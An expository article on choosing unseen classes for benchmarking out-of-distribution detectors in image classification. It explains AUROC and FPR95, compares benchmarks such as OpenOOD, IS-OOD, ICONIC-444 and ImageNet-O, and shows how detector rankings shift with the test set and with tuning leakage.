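# Choosing the Unseen Classes Used to Compare Out-of-Distribution Detectors

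## Detectors, unseen classes and the scores used to compare them

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs a trained model has no sound basis for classifying. An image classifier can only sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, so one trained on ten kinds of animal will call a photograph of a lorry one of those animals. A detector is meant to flag such pictures. The system around it can then ask a person for help, move to a safe state or decline to answer, as *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes.

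A high probability from a classifier doesn't reliably show that an input resembles its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But they also found that the probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so a detector can use it to help tell them apart.

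Researchers test a detector by showing it images from unseen classes, which are absent from the training labels. Images from these classes are out-of-distribution (OOD), and images from the training classes are in-distribution (ID). The test result depends heavily on which unseen classes researchers pick. They disagree on whether to test all competing detectors on the same set of unseen classes or each on a set fitted to it.

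### Classifier, confidence function, detector

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) define a classifier as a function f from images to the ID labels, so f gets every OOD image wrong. They pair f with a confidence function, κ (kappa), which turns the classifier's response to an image into a single number. A higher number should mean that the image is more likely to be ID. Together, f and κ form a detector, which also needs a threshold to make decisions. It accepts images that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest.

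Two confidence functions serve as running examples. Both start from the logits, the raw numbers, one per class, that the classifier's last layer produces. The softmax function converts logits o₁, …, o_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(o_c) / [exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K)]

Softmax response, also known as maximum softmax probability, takes the largest of these probabilities as κ. Max-logit skips the conversion and takes the largest logit. An example with three invented images and a three-class classifier shows the difference.

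| Logits | Softmax response | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 9, 5, 4 | 0.98 | 9 |

The image with logits 5, 5, 0 fits two classes equally well, as a dog might fit two similar breeds. Softmax splits the probability between them, which halves the confidence even though the image is familiar. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives this reason for preferring max-logit when a classifier has hundreds of overlapping classes.

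The image with logits 9, 5, 4 shows the opposite loss. Its logits are those of the top row with 4 added to each, but its softmax response is the same. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, prove that this holds for any amount added equally to all logits. Softmax response keeps what they call sharpness, which is how far the best class stands out from the others. It discards the level, which is how strongly the image matches anything at all, whereas max-logit keeps it.

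Which κ is better depends on the classifier it is used with, so "detector" has to mean the classifier and κ together. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced softmax response with max-logit on one vision transformer, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution fell from 51.9% to 37.8%. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the same change raised that share from 64.7% to 71.5%.

### AUROC and FPR95

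Plain accuracy is a bad measure here. If 99 of every 100 test images are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore turned to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves, but the area under it has a simpler reading. Draw one ID image and one OOD image at random:

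AUROC = Pr[κ(ID image) > κ(OOD image)]

A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and four OOD images the scores 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image gives 16 pairs. The ID images at 0.95 and 0.80 each score higher than all four OOD images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than two. The ID image scores higher in 13 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

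FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold instead. It is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is as high as possible while still accepting at least 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.40. Two of the four OOD images, those at 0.70 and 0.50, are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image, and reported that it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one test.

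Detectors with the same AUROC can differ in FPR95. A second detector with the same OOD scores, but with ID scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, also ranks 13 of 16 pairs correctly. Its threshold has to drop to 0.20 to accept the last ID image. At that threshold it also accepts three of the four OOD images, so its FPR95 is 75%.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID images as the "positive" class and others OOD images, so "FPR95" refers to two different quantities. When OOD images are positive, the threshold must flag 95% of them, and the error is the share of ID images also flagged. This is again 50% for the first toy detector, but 25% for the second, because only the ID image at 0.20 scores below the OOD images. The second detector therefore wins under this convention,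 although the first wins on the same scores when ID images are positive.

Both conventions remain in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as the positive class, while *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses another name, FNR@95, for the OOD-positive quantity. FPR95 here always means the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

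Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, so they can compare a softmax response, which lies between 0 and 1, with a logit, which can be any number. However, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that two detectors with perfect AUROC can differ greatly in the gap between their ID and OOD scores, and a narrow gap makes the choice of a working threshold delicate.

### Group AUROC as an average

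Test sets usually contain many unseen classes. When the classes have equal numbers of images, the AUROC of the whole group is the average of the AUROCs for each class. Suppose we split the four OOD images of the first toy detector into two classes, a hard one with scores 0.70 and 0.50 and an easy one with scores 0.30 and 0.10. The ID images score higher in 5 of the 8 pairs with the hard class, an AUROC of 0.625, and in all 8 pairs with the easy class, an AUROC of 1. The average is 0.8125, the same as the 13/16 found before.

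This is no accident. Let there be N ID images and m unseen classes with n test images each. The group then has N·m·n pairs, of which every class supplies N·n. Dividing the total number of wins by N·m·n gives the same result as dividing each class's wins by N·n and averaging over the m classes:

AUROC(group) = [AUROC(class 1) + … + AUROC(class m)] / m

If the classes have different numbers of images, the plain average becomes an average weighted by each class's share of the OOD images. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proves the general form. In the toy set, tripling the images of the hard class while keeping its AUROC at 0.625 would lower the group's AUROC to about 0.72.

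The rule requires every unseen class to be compared with the same ID images. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that AUROC is not additive when positives and negatives are both split into groups, because the sum omits comparisons between one group's positives and another group's negatives. Galil and colleagues meet the conditions by using 50 test images for every unseen class and the same set of ID images for all of them.

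FPR95 averages in the same way, provided the threshold is set from the ID images alone. At the toy threshold of 0.40, both hard-class images pass and neither easy-class image does, so the two classes have false positive rates of 100% and 0%, which average to the 50% computed above.

How hard an unseen class is for a given detector does not depend on which other unseen classes are in the test set. The group of 1,000 classes with the lowest AUROC for that detector is therefore the 1,000 classes with the lowest individual AUROCs.

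An average can also hide poor results on individual classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues paired a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, a κ based on how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training class. Its mean FPR95 over 64 unseen classes was 27.5%, the best in their study, but its FPR95 for the Galápagos fur seal was 98%. Its usual mistake was to classify the seal as a sea lion.

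### ImageNet and WordNet

Most of the evidence on choosing unseen classes comes from the ImageNet family of image collections. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and is the standard training set for image classifiers. ImageNet-21k contains those classes and has 21,843 in total. Researchers train on ImageNet-1k and look for unseen classes in the rest of ImageNet-21k.

The labels of both come from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy from general to specific. ImageNet's makers searched the web for images using each set's keywords and had people check the images against the set's definition.

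ImageNet-21k has labels at many levels of the class hierarchy, which complicates the search for unseen classes. For example, "brown bear" is a class in ImageNet-1k and "bear" is a class in ImageNet-21k, but a picture labeled "bear" may well show a brown bear. Galil and colleagues therefore remove every class that is above or below a training class in the hierarchy. Even then, a picture's label may not cover everything the picture shows. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts an image as OOD only if no object of a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background.

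### Why testers have to choose

A detector can be tested on ID data using held-out images of the training classes. OOD data is harder to choose because the unseen classes a system will meet are, almost by definition, unknown when its makers test it. Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that there is no way to draw a random sample from the concepts that might turn up, so somebody has to pick a set of classes to stand in for them. Galil and colleagues count about 2.5 × 10^1722 ways to pick 1,000 classes from some 20,000 unseen ones.

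An example from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues shows how much the choice of unseen classes can change a score. They applied ODIN to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. With the same classifier, κ and threshold throughout, the detector let through 4.3% of images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, 11.4% of images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 50.9% of photographs of house numbers.

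A common response is to sort test sets by difficulty into near-OOD, whose classes closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD, whose classes hardly resemble them. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. They found resemblance too ambiguous to judge for the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1k, so they grouped its test sets by how well detectors performed on them and called the harder ones near. Papers on new methods, such as *RankOOD* (2025), have adopted these groupings.

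The gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores is large. With a ResNet-50 ImageNet-1k classifier, softmax response scored an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images, while max-logit scored 76.5% and 89.6%. Max-logit's lead is over four points on the far sets but only about half a point on the near ones, so the size of an improvement depends on the mix of near and far images. Galil and colleagues grade difficulty more finely, using eleven severity levels computed separately for each detector.

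### Three meanings of a fair comparison

Researchers in this field all want to compare detectors fairly, but they define fairness differently. Invented AUROCs for two detectors on three unseen classes of equal size illustrate these differences.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

One way to compare two detectors is to test them on the same inputs. Here B scores higher, 0.83 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues offer a fair evaluation in this sense, because they use the same data and protocol for every method.

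Another way to compare detectors is to test each on the inputs it finds hardest. A scores 0.70 on its worst class, class 1, and B scores 0.60 on its worst, class 3, so A does better, even though the two scores come from different images. Galil and colleagues defend this kind of comparison by analogy. They argue that to test a fish and a monkey on what each finds hardest, one should make the fish climb a tree and the monkey swim.

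Which detector will do better in a given use depends on how often each unseen class appears there. If 80% of the unseen images come from class 3 and the rest come equally from the other two, A scores about 0.79 and B 0.67. If only 10% come from class 3, B leads by about 0.92 to 0.73. Someone who does not know the proportions cannot tell from the table which detector will do better, even if its entries are accurate.

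Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress that a working system needs one threshold, fixed before the unseen classes arrive, and that a missed OOD image may do more or less harm than a false alarm. Results also depend on the training classes. When De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on seventeen sets of ID classes, every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a single figure can show which detector is best for every application. They ask researchers to publish the result for each unseen class, so that readers can give most weight to the classes they expect to meet.

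## Shared test sets: how they are chosen and how rankings change with them

Researchers use several rules to choose the shared set on which they test every detector. Each rule fixes some features of the test and leaves others to the person who builds it.

### Splitting one dataset or borrowing others

The simplest way to choose unseen classes is to split the classes of a single dataset. Researchers might train a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as unseen classes. All ten come from the same collection of small photographs, so a detector can't succeed by detecting a different image size or style. Researchers choose how many classes to hold out, then select them at random.

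The choice of held-out classes matters, and there are 210 ways to hold out four classes of ten. Training on the six animal classes and holding out the four vehicle classes is likely to make an easier test than training on cats and trucks and holding out dogs and cars. Each choice also changes the ID data along with the OOD data, so it needs a new classifier. Zhang and colleagues add that such splits leave few classes on either side, which makes them a poor model of real use.

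The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark uses whole existing datasets as its out-of-distribution test sets. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, the near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (photographs of species), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

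Everyone who uses the OpenOOD benchmark gets the same images in the same groups. Its builders chose the datasets and how much each one counts. OpenOOD averages AUROC over the datasets in a group, so SSB-hard and NINCO have equal weight. Because NINCO has about one-eighth as many images, each of its images counts about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image.

Borrowed datasets also need cleaning, because they weren't designed as sets of unseen classes. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because they overlapped with the training classes. They left out two popular test sets whose images contain obvious processing artifacts, because a detector can flag those images from the artifacts alone. To limit differences in style, they made sure every near-OOD group included at least one dataset from the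 same source as the ID data.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-1k test sets by detector performance, so the large gap between near and far scores comes partly from the sorting. The gap is therefore not independent evidence that unseen classes are harder to detect when they resemble the training classes.

### Choosing classes by meaning

SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2022) introduced in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* They measured how far each candidate class lies from the ImageNet-1k classes in the WordNet hierarchy, then put the closest candidates in a hard set and the most distant in an easy one. For bird species, they compared attributes such as bill shape instead.

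No detector influences this choice, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The experimenter still picks the distance measure and the cut-off points. Distance in a hierarchy of meanings can also differ from visual resemblance. In WordNet, a dolphin is closer to a bat than to a shark because dolphins and bats are both mammals.

In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati and colleagues (2024) use semantic similarity at an earlier step, to decide which classes count as unseen. They take classes from ImageNet and Places365 and assign each one to the ID or OOD side according to its similarity to the training classes. Similarity can be measured in several ways, and the measured performance of detectors depends on which one the experimenter chooses.

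### Grading single images

Images of one class can differ a great deal in how closely they resemble the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IS-OOD, a benchmark that grades about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21k by their distance from ImageNet-1k instead of dividing them into ID and OOD. It grades each image on both semantic shift, which is a difference in what the image shows, and covariate shift, which is a difference in how the image shows it, as between a photograph and a sketch.

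The grading uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers, called features, so that an image and its description get similar features. Long and colleagues trained a transformation of these features to put content in one half and style in the other. They trained it on text because text is easy to edit. Changing "a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog" should alter the style half, and replacing "dog" with "cat" should alter the content half. They then applied the transformation to each test image, measured how far each half lay from its tenth-nearest neighbor in ImageNet-1k, and divided each distance into eight levels, which gives 64 groups.

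The separation seems to work fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1k images correctly using only the content half of the features, 7.3% using only the style half, and 70.1% using all of them.

This rule applies one outside measure of difficulty to every detector and needs no human labeling of individual images. The experimenter chooses the outside model, the way of separating content from style, and the boundaries between levels. Long and colleagues describe CLIP as a "referee" and assume that its training covered all the relevant images. They criticize Galil and colleagues' difficulty levels because they come from models trained only on the ID classes, whose outputs on other images may be wrong. But Galil and colleagues want to measure how hard a class is for a given detector, which includes recording that detector's errors.

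The real images are spread unevenly across the 64 groups. The group with the highest level of both shifts has 38,703 images, while no images combine the highest covariate shift with the lowest semantic shift. Long and colleagues therefore also made a version of the benchmark with 5,000 synthetic images in each group.

### Photographing classes for the purpose

For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) created new photographs for OOD research. They sent nuts, grains, pasta, stones, broken glass and other small objects through an industrial sorting machine, which photographed each one in mid-fall against a blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes. A later check of 63,936 images found only 25 with an unexpected object.

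The dataset has four training tasks, from seven almond-related classes in the smallest to 324 kinds of food in the largest. Foods outside the chosen task are near-OOD, and non-food objects are far-OOD. Images from four public collections, including ImageNet, form an "extreme" group, and computer-generated patterns such as noise and plain colors form a synthetic group. The near and far groups have 500 images per class, so no class dominates either group.

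The ID, near-OOD and far-OOD images all have the same camera, lighting and background. The experimenters chose the objects and classed food as near-OOD and non-food as far-OOD. The far-OOD objects aren't always easier to detect. On the almond task, one of the strongest detectors wrongly accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts (near-OOD) and 90.6% of wood pellets (far-OOD).

A further rule, which produced the test set ImageNet-O, is to collect images that one particular model gets wrong.

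### Changing only the unseen classes

These rules produce different sets, and detectors may rank differently from one set to another. The cleanest way to check is to replace only the OOD images and keep the classifier, the ID images and the confidence functions fixed. OpenOOD's results for a single ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1k allow this comparison. They include 19 confidence functions that can be applied to a trained classifier without retraining it. The ranks below are by AUROC among those 19.

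| Confidence function | Near-OOD AUROC | Near rank | Far-OOD AUROC | Far rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 1 | 95.7% | 1 |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 2 | 93.7% | 2 |
| Softmax response | 76.0% | 7 | 85.2% | 15 |
| ViM | 72.1% | 14 | 92.7% | 3 |
| KNN | 71.1% | 15 | 90.2% | 7 |

Before the classifier computes the logits, ASH removes a large share of its internal activations and ReAct clips the highest ones. The two methods rank first and second on both groups, so part of the ranking stays the same when the unseen classes change. Zhang and colleagues also found that methods with better far-OOD scores tend to have better near-OOD scores.

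Below the top of the ranking, the order changes a lot between near-OOD and far-OOD images. ViM combines the logits with the internal features they come from, and KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of nearby training images. Both do worse than softmax response on near-OOD images and better on far-OOD images. A researcher who tested only on far-OOD sets would call ViM a clear improvement on softmax response and miss its worse results on near-OOD images.

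Results on ICONIC-444 show a similar pattern. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 confidence functions and averaged the results over the four training tasks and two network designs. GRAM, which checks whether features in several layers of the network occur together as they did in training, had the highest AUROC on all four OOD groups. ATS uses activations inside the network to adjust the softmax for each image. It ranked 18th on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 76.4%, and second on the extreme group, with 99.8%.

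Long and colleagues tested eight confidence functions on a ResNet-50 using the images of IS-OOD, which are graded by semantic shift. For each further level of shift, the AUROC of softmax response rose by about 5.6 points. The increase was only 1.3 points for GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, and 0.8 for RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features. Over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest, softmax response therefore gains about 39 points and GradNorm about 9, so the choice of level can change the difference between their AUROCs by about 30 points.

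These rates also depend on the images. On the computer-generated version, the rise per level was 2.3 points for softmax response and 2.9 for GradNorm, so GradNorm, which had responded much less to semantic shift, now responded slightly more. Long and colleagues point out that generated images tend to show a single object, while many ImageNet-21k photographs show several, and that this affects how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. Two tests that use the same grading rule can therefore give quite different results for the same confidence function.

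### Why one method can't win on every pair

An earlier study, *No True State-of-the-Art?*, varied both the ID and OOD data, combining three ID datasets with seven OOD datasets to make 16 usable pairs. It trained the same network design throughout and used no OOD images for tuning. No method beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance beat softmax response on 14 and ODIN on 12, and ODIN beat softmax response on 14.

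These counts are less even than the title suggests. Softmax response lost to each of the other two on 14 of 16 pairs, which is informative even though the pairs share datasets and so are not independent trials. More troubling, when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth, Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on only 3 pairs instead of 12, and softmax response beat Mahalanobis distance on 9. The researchers attribute the decline to Mahalanobis distance's need for a covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary together, which takes many images to estimate well.

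To show that such reversals can arise without any flaw in the experiment, they built two toy datasets of points on a plane, each with two ID classes. One detector uses the softmax response of a linear classifier, which separates the classes with a straight line. The other uses the distance from a test point to the nearest training point. Both methods classify every ID test point correctly.

In the first toy dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the dividing line and all the training points. A linear classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from its line, so it is more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point. The AUROC of softmax response is therefore 0. The distance method has an AUROC of 1 because the OOD points are so far from the training points.

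In the second, the OOD points lie close to the dividing line, where softmax response is low, so softmax response has an AUROC of 1. Most of the ID points are widely scattered, but a few lie right beside the OOD points. The OOD points are therefore close to training data while many ID test points are not, which lowers the distance method's AUROC to 0.325, worse than guessing.

Each method uses a different sign of unfamiliarity, and which sign is informative depends on how the data are arranged. Better tuning or more test images wouldn't remove the reversal. Any claim that one of these methods is better than the other therefore needs to be limited to certain kinds of ID and OOD data.

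### Changing the training classes or the model

In recent work, rankings have changed most when the ID data changed. De la Jara and colleagues used CLIP as the classifier. Each CLIP logit measures how well an image matches a class name, so they could change the ID classes without further training by supplying a different list of names. For most of their seventeen ID datasets, they kept the same pool of OOD images, taken from OpenOOD's five test sets for ImageNet-1k.

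The table gives FPR95 for four of their seven detectors on six of the ID datasets. Lower is better.

| ID dataset | Softmax response | Max-logit | Mahalanobis distance | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 68% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97% | 40% | 0% | 45% |
| Clipart | 82% | 97% | 37% | 37% |
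| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 39% | 89% |

Mahalanobis distance has the lowest average error over the ID datasets, 34.9%, but it fails to detect 96% of OOD images when ImageNet-1k is the ID dataset. NegLabel, which also compares each image with WordNet words that don't name ID classes, has a slightly higher average error and a worst case of 89%.

Some of these errors may not be real, because De la Jara and colleagues did not remove every OOD image that might show an ID class. They say their shared pool allows such overlap. This matters most for max-logit, whose error exceeds 80% only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics. The other six detectors also exceed 80% on at least one ID dataset outside that group, so the finding that every detector fails badly somewhere depends on the overlap only for max-logit.

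They explain the reversals through the level and sharpness of the logits. In an invented example, a classifier for three bird species gives a photograph of a bird logits of 9, 8 and 8, because the bird matches all three species well. It gives a photograph of a kettle 3, 1 and 1, because the kettle matches none of them. Max-logit scores the bird 9 and the kettle 3, correctly ranking the bird higher. Softmax response scores the bird 0.58 and the kettle 0.79, reversing the order, because the kettle's top logit exceeds its other logits by more.

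The same thing happens with a widely used variant of softmax response called MCM, which divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. When T is large compared with the spread of the logits, and there are K classes,

MCM ≈ 1/K + (largest logit − mean logit) / (K·T)

Only the gap between the largest logit and the mean varies between images. In the example, this gap is 0.67 for the bird and 1.33 for the kettle.

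On CUB-200, where the level separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, MCM has an FPR95 of 23% and max-logit has 2%. MCM has the advantage on ImageNet-1k because a typical ID image matches one of the thousand varied names much better than the rest, while a far-OOD image has no clear best match. Satellite images and line drawings have no clear best match even when they are ID, so MCM does little better than chance on them. When De la Jara and colleagues took random subsets of the ImageNet classes, max-logit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew.

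They tested this explanation by restoring the missing information. Their method converts a detector's score, a level score and a sharpness score into percentiles among ID images and keeps the lowest of the three. On five benchmark tasks, this reduced the gap in FPR95 between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. For MCM, adding the level lowered the average error from 42.6% to 32.0%, while adding random noise instead raised it to 54.1%. These results support the explanation, although the researchers had developed the method on smaller versions of the same five tasks. Applying the method to MCM with three models on these tasks increased the error in 5 of 15 cases.

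Changing only the model can also change which detector ranks first. De la Jara and colleagues compared five detectors on CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, three vision-language models that match images with text. They grouped the ID datasets into 13 units, and the best detector differed between models in 7 of them. Few of these differences came from near-ties. When they resampled the images, the same detector ranked first more than 95% of the time in 33 of the 39 combinations of unit and model. One of the five detectors examines separate patches of each image, which the three models process in different ways. When that detector is excluded, the best detector still differs between models in 5 units.

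GRAM's rank also changed, from first on ICONIC-444 to 16th of 19 on both OOD groups in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1k results. The two tests used different networks, and Krumpl and colleagues ran a modified version of the code, so the ID data may not explain the whole difference. Their explanation is that uniform photographs of single objects produce compact clusters of features, which suit methods that model the features statistically. The distance between classes, relative to the spread within them, was 3.67 on ICONIC-444 and 1.31 on ImageNet-1k.

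De la Jara and colleagues kept the OOD pool mostly the same, so their work mainly shows that a detector that does well with ImageNet-1k as the ID training set may do badly with another, whichever unseen classes the tester chooses. Compared with MCM, NegLabel cut FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1k but raised it by 38.4 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The researchers attribute this to WordNet, which covers the differences in ImageNet-style tests well and those in other tests poorly. SSB-hard also draws its unseen classes from WordNet, so a shared set of this kind may favor detectors that use the same vocabulary.

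### Keeping the tuning data out of the test

So far, the detectors could not adapt to the OOD images in the test. But researchers use OOD images to tune the settings of many methods, and even to train some of them. A shared test set is then no longer equally new to every detector.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) measured how much this matters. Researchers usually tune a detector to separate an ID dataset from an OOD dataset, then test it on new images from the same two datasets. The paper's procedure, OD-test, tunes the detector in the same way but tests how well it separates new ID images from a third dataset. Shafaei et al. ran OD-test on all 308 usable combinations of three datasets and reported accuracy on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing scores 50%.

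A plain classifier trained to tell the ID dataset from the OOD dataset was almost perfect under the usual procedure, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. Such a classifier can learn to recognize the particular OOD dataset it trained on, which is of little use for detecting other OOD data. In general, the methods that could adapt most to the OOD images had the most inflated scores.

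Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, made the same point with finer measurements. They fitted each detector twice, using the same ID images. One version used half of the OOD dataset that would later serve as the test, and the other used only different OOD datasets. They then scored both on the unused half of the test dataset. For each dataset t, let w(t) be the AUROC of the first version and h(t) the AUROC of the second. The inflation is the average difference over all the datasets:

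inflation = average over t of [w(t) − h(t)]

They ran this on 11 classifiers for ImageNet-1k and 6 network designs for CIFAR-100. The table shows the average AUROC for detectors with increasing freedom to adapt.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet-1k, same dataset | ImageNet-1k, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
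| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the linear rule on all features beats the detector with no fitting by almost 14 points under the usual procedure, which takes tuning images from the test dataset. When the test dataset is held out from tuning, the linear rule trails by 6 points.

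Lee and Kang give a formula for the loss. Take the average features of OOD dataset t and subtract the average features of the ID data. The result is an arrow, Δₜ, that points from the ID data towards that dataset. A linear rule fitted on dataset t follows this arrow. A rule fitted on the other datasets follows their average arrow, which makes some angle θₜ with the first. The loss in separation between ID and OOD scores, in units of their spread, is

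‖Δₜ‖ · (1 − cos θₜ)

where ‖Δₜ‖ is the length of the arrow. If all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction, the angle is zero and nothing is lost. If dataset t lies at right angles to the others, the rule fitted on them doesn't separate it from the ID data at all. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

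The angle depends largely on whether the rule has access to class identity. Lee and Kang compared two linear rules that take an image's distances to the training classes as input. One receives the distances in a fixed class order, and the other receives them sorted by size. Only the first can learn that a certain OOD dataset tends to fall near certain classes. In versions with 13 inputs each, the inflation on ImageNet-1k was 11.5 points for the unsorted distances and 2.3 for the sorted ones.

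Tuning does not always inflate results. When Lee and Kang chose a single constant on the validation images that OpenOOD provides, the inflation was practically zero on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues keep the classes of those images out of the test, but the images come from datasets that also supply test images (OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1k and TinyImageNet for CIFAR). New classes from the same dataset are a weaker safeguard than a new dataset, and a detector with many adjustable parts might still benefit from being tuned on images from that dataset. Shared sets therefore need to keep tuning classes strictly separate from test classes, and for flexible detectors it is safer to separate whole datasets.

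### What re-scoring can settle

Re-scoring the same detectors on another set can refute a general claim that one is better than another. It can also show how much the answer depends on the mix of unseen classes. On ImageNet-1k, softmax response leads ViM by 3.9 points of AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets and trails it by 7.5 points on the far-OOD sets. Because AUROC averages over groups of OOD images, the lead in a mixed test is the weighted average of these two differences. If p is the near-OOD share of the test, the two methods tie when

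3.9p = 7.5(1 − p)

which gives a p of about 0.65. Softmax response wins any test in which more than about 65% of the OOD images are near-OOD, and ViM wins the rest, provided that the datasets within each group keep equal weights.

The scores contain no information about the right value of p. Preferring the set on which detectors differ most isn't safe, because a flaw in the images can produce large differences. Agreement between two sets doesn't prove their quality either, since both may come from the same source and share its gaps. A food-sorting company can reasonably give most weight to stray nuts and grains because it knows what tends to fall onto its conveyor belts. The builder of a general benchmark lacks this kind of knowledge and has to justify the choice of classes in another way.

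## Test sets built from one model's failures

A benchmark builder can also select for difficulty by collecting unseen images that an existing detector gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O this way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They wanted a more natural test than the textures, scenes and synthetic blobs then in use, some of which a detector could flag from local image statistics alone.

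One such test set was built by removing the ImageNet-1k classes from ImageNet-21k and keeping the images that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to a known class with a high softmax response. Graduate students then picked out 2,000 clear images by hand, having memorized the ID classes so that they could reject pictures that also showed a known object. The set includes pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks much like the ID class triceratops.

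Everyone who uses ImageNet-O tests on the same 2,000 images, but each image is there because one detector, ResNet-50 with softmax response, failed on it.

### How one detector's failures distort a comparison

Suppose we run three detectors on the same 1,000 unseen images. Detectors A and B each wrongly accept 200 of them as ID, and C wrongly accepts 100. A and B share 80 errors, and all of C's errors are also errors of A. The table shows the share of images each detector wrongly accepts, both on all the images and on a test set made of A's failures.

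| Test set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| A's 200 failures | 100% | 40% | 50% |

Detectors A and B are equally good overall, but A looks far worse on the second set, which contains only A's failures. C makes half as many errors as B overall, yet ranks behind B on that set because A also makes every error C makes. A score on such a set depends on both how good the detector is and how closely its errors resemble those of the model used to select the examples.

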